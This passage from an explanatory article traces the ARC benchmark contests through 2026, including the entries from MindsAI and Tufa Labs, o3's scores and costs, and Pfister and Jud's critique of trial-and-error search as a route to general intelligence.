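People seem to be good at that choice. LeGris and colleagues reproduced about half of the wrong human answers they studied on the original ARC tasks, and only 1.7% of those came from a rule that fitted all the examples. Cole and Osman argue that training on many puzzles gives a network a similar preference for simple rules that people find natural. That preference cannot fully explain the Gemini result, because the same model produced both the programs and the direct answers. The model may have lost something when it turned its idea into exact code. Allowing ordinary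 Python narrowed the gap, but 21 tasks were still solved only by direct answers, and 9 only by programs.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to programs, since the direct method could make slightly more calls to the model. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also ran a search without a language model, and it found no program that fitted all the examples of any task. Blind search of the kind that won in 2020 and 2022 no longer seems to work on these harder puzzles.

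### MindsAI and Tufa Labs since 2024

MindsAI became the core research team of Tufa Labs, an AI research company. In the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, it came third with 12.64%. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% with a system based on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and many artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes MindsAI's entry as a heavily engineered version of test-time fine-tuning. It also says that all the winning entries were open source, so MindsAI had published its code this time. Cole and Osman's paper received an honourable mention.

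Tufa Labs also entered a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its entry, StochasticGoose, won in the summer of 2025 with 12.58%, almost twice the runner-up's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Dries Smit as StochasticGoose's lead developer and Cole as an adviser.

By 2026, Tufa Labs was using programs as well. Its next ARC-AGI-3 entry, The Duck, won a prize for the best open-source system at the end of June. The Duck uses a language model that writes and runs Python code as it plays, then uses the result to choose its next action. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-built tools made it worse, and attributed its progress to better underlying models and the ability to process images.

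ARC Prize published the final results for 2026 on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, a mark nobody had reached in 2024.

At least one leading system again relied on programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several AI agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. Frieder compressed the underlying language model, which has 176 billion parameters, to run on four graphics processors. It is unclear whether Tufa Labs used a similar method on ARC-AGI-2 or still fine-tuned a network on every puzzle.

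## Does a high ARC score show progress toward general intelligence?

In December 2024, OpenAI's new model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC's semi-private test set. The best entry in that year's contest had reached 55.5% on the private set. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

OpenAI did not disclose what the run cost. The usual estimate of $346,000 is extrapolated from a smaller run, which scored 75.7% and cost $2,012, or about $20 per task. Willison (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the larger run used roughly 172 times as much computing, and 172 times $2,012 is about $346,000. ARC Prize's later paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives much higher estimates, of $200 per task for the smaller run and $20,000 per task for the larger one.

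### Chollet's reading of o3

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough", but did not think o3 was AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that ARC is "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, and a smart person to score over 95% without training.

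ARC Prize aims to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and people. When AI closes the gap on one test, the organisers look for another kind of task that people still find easier. A high score can therefore show that AI has gained an important ability, but no ARC score would count as proof of AGI. The weakness of this position is that no score would require Chollet to change his mind.

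### Why Pfister and Jud disagreed

Lab42's own researchers were more sceptical. In January 2025, Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that o3's score was not due to intelligence at all. They began with Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it. A skill achieves a specific goal under known conditions, whereas intelligence creates new skills for unknown conditions. On their definition, an agent is more intelligent

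- the more efficiently it achieves its goals,
- the more diverse those goals are,
- the more diverse the worlds in which it can achieve them, and
- the less knowledge it needs.

A "world" can be the physical universe, a computer game or a system of logic. "Knowledge" includes any skills the agent already has. Unlike Chollet, Pfister and Jud give no formula for weighing these factors, and they do not limit the goals to ones that matter to people.

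Any such general definition of intelligence faces a mathematical objection. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible optimisation problem, which seems to imply that none can be more intelligent than another. Pfister and Jud reply that intelligence only has to work in worlds with some regularities, because there is nothing to learn in a completely random one. However, building in more assumptions about these regularities makes a system more efficient where the assumptions hold and less useful where they don't.

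They object that all ARC puzzles have the same structure. A small set of grid operations can express every rule, they say, citing Hodel's language as an example. The solver therefore only has to find the right combination of operations, not work out how to represent the problem, which is often harder. Since each puzzle comes with solved examples, the solver can test as many combinations as its computer can handle before submitting an answer.

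Most problems outside mathematics and puzzles do not allow a solver to try many solutions and keep one that works. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver cannot test several ways of taking a corner to find one that avoids a crash. A robot could practise in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud argue that this works only if we already know the relevant conditions well enough to simulate them. They conclude that such "massive trialling" cannot be a basis for AGI.

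ARC Prize has accepted part of this criticism. Its ARC-AGI-2 paper says that nearly half of the original private tasks might be vulnerable to brute-force search, and that this "considerably dilutes" what we can learn from a score.

However, the argument has two gaps. Pfister and Jud acknowledge that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits logical operations such as AND and OR, which several puzzles use, and that it is unclear whether derived concepts such as prime numbers are allowed. If the list is incomplete, a solver may have to invent operations as well as combine existing ones. The second gap is that they treat a rule as correct whenever it reproduces every example, although many of Gemini's programs did so and still failed the test.

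### The benchmark they wanted instead

Pfister and Jud proposed testing AI in about ten simulated worlds that neither the system nor its programmers know in advance. In one, the AI might control a robot on Mars and build housing for astronauts. In another, it might use an alien body to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. A third might be a strategy game against people. In a fourth, the AI might be unable to act and only have to predict from data how well a new product will sell.

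A system would never enter the same world twice, and its score would depend on how fully and efficiently it met its goals. The organisers could start with simpler worlds and make them harder as AI improved. They could also account for training time, which is not part of the ARC score.

The variety would make the test harder to prepare for, but also make its results harder to interpret. Nobody knows how well a person would do in a four-dimensional universe, so a low score there would not show that a system falls short of human intelligence. The designers' choice of regularities for each world would also favour some systems over others. Pfister and Jud left many of these details open and did not build the benchmark.

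### Learning during the test

Cole and Osman of MindsAI saw more value in ARC scores. They argued that learning a new abstraction during the test is the ability ARC was meant to detect. Training on each puzzle had tripled their network's score, so most of its successes depended on what it learned during the test.

Pfister and Jud would probably reply that the important learning took place before the test. They regard training on artificial ARC puzzles as a sign that a system relies on skill. MindsAI's results give them some support, because test-time training helped much less when the network had been trained on fewer puzzles beforehand. But people also learn new things faster when they have relevant experience, and we don't usually conclude that they learned nothing new.

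### How much of o3's score did computing buy?

o3 already scored 75.7% in its cheaper run, and spending about 172 times as much raised the score to 87.5%. On the lower cost estimate, that increase cost about $29,000 for each additional task solved. The cheaper run beat every contest entry, though both runs used far more computing than the contest allowed.

It is also unclear whether o3 worked as Pfister and Jud assumed. They relied on Chollet's explanation that the model was so expensive because it had to explore an enormous number of paths "through program space". This was an interpretation from outside OpenAI. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that researchers disagreed about how the model reasoned. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle the matter. Even if o3 did search, a language model can describe a rule in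 its own words, so it does not have to choose from a fixed list of operations, as Hodel's program did.

A deeper disagreement concerns whether repeated attempts can be intelligent. Pfister and Jud wanted systems that find the answer on the first few tries. ARC Prize (2025) took almost the opposite view. Its analysis of that year's contest, which featured systems that repeatedly improve their own answers, said that in information-theoretic terms "refinement is intelligence". A reasonable middle position is that repeated attempts count for more when each one uses what went wrong before, as happens when a system revises its programs but not in blind search.

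Cost has since become a weaker objection. The best 2025 contest entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task they solved, which came to roughly $12 to $14 per correct answer. Frieder's much higher score in 2026 took four graphics processors and at most twelve hours. These figures leave out the cost of training the models, so they do not fully answer Pfister and Jud's objection.

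Search can also produce a score cheaply. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without any neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 per task. It evolves programs and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. Guided search can therefore solve some of the harder puzzles, though far fewer than the best systems can.

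### Has practice spoiled the test?

ARC Prize now believes that training on similar puzzles has compromised both of its grid benchmarks. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little left to work out during the test, even if the test tasks had been kept secret.

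As evidence, the paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles. However, the original puzzles and their colours are all over the internet, so the test does not show that Google trained the model on millions of artificial ones.

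Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's language model was more than 2,000 times larger. The small network probably has little general ability, so its result also suggests that a specialized system can score about a third.

### Gains on one version did not carry over at first

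If o3 and the contest winners had acquired a general ability to infer rules, they should have done reasonably well on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine more rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. ARC Prize published these scores on the two semi-private sets in May 2025:

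| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Kaggle winner, 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |

ARC Prize regards scores below 5% as little more than noise, so the systems that had solved half of the old puzzles were barely distinguishable from a brute-force program written in 2020. The table shows the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, which was weaker than the one tested in December 2024. People also found the new puzzles harder, but they solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and at least two people solved each task.

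This is good evidence that a high score on the original ARC did not show a broad ability to reason about new puzzles. But the gap soon closed, and by December 2026 four contest teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The improvement could have come from better reasoning, more practice on similar puzzles or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Games that penalise trial and error

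ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to what Pfister and Jud asked for. The player starts each game on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to make practice less useful.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human benchmark by the number of actions the AI took and squaring the result. If the benchmark is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that blindly tries everything will therefore score close to zero even if it eventually wins. Later levels count for more than early ones.

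At launch, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

Part of the gap came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. A low ARC score does not always show that a model lacks an ability.

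According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that software built specifically for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. The distinction matters because benchmark-specific software can be very effective without being general. In an earlier ARC Prize experiment, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

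ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its internal reasoning.

| Model | Date of report | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
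| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

These results are the best available evidence against Pfister and Jud's claim about trial and error. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own shorthand and used them to plan, so it built a representation of the problem, which Pfister and Jud said the original ARC never required. Its performance also didn't come from spending more on guesses. In the standard set-up, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% for about $26,000, while the medium setting scored 38.6% for $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one.

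Frieder's contest entry learned in a similar way. Without training on the test games, it tried a few actions at a time and recorded which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This fits Cole and Osman's view that learning during the test is what matters, although Frieder's system learned by writing notes and theirs by adjusting a network.

The evidence still doesn't show that a model could handle a coffee machine or a car. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not reasoning steps, so once a model has worked out the rules, it can go through any number of plans before acting. The games don't advance until the player moves, some have an undo button, and mistakes use up moves but do no lasting damage. It is also unclear how much the developers trained their models on similar games.

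Results from mathematics do not fill this gap. Faisal reports that ARC Prize attributed AI's recent proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude, to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The proofs are major achievements, but Pfister and Jud accept that unrestricted trialling works in some fields, including mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

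### Pfister's forecast

In February 2024, Pfister thought human-level AI was perhaps ten to twenty years away. When he wrote about Lab42's new approaches in December 2025, the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was still 24%.

A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize had released only as a preview when he wrote. His forecast could still be right, since none of these tests covers all the problems that people can handle. But scores have improved so quickly that the later part of his range looks less likely. Much of the improvement came from systems built on language models, which he and Jud had thought an unsuitable basis for AGI. ARC still does not measure the everyday abilities he asked for in December 2025, such as coping with an untidy kitchen.
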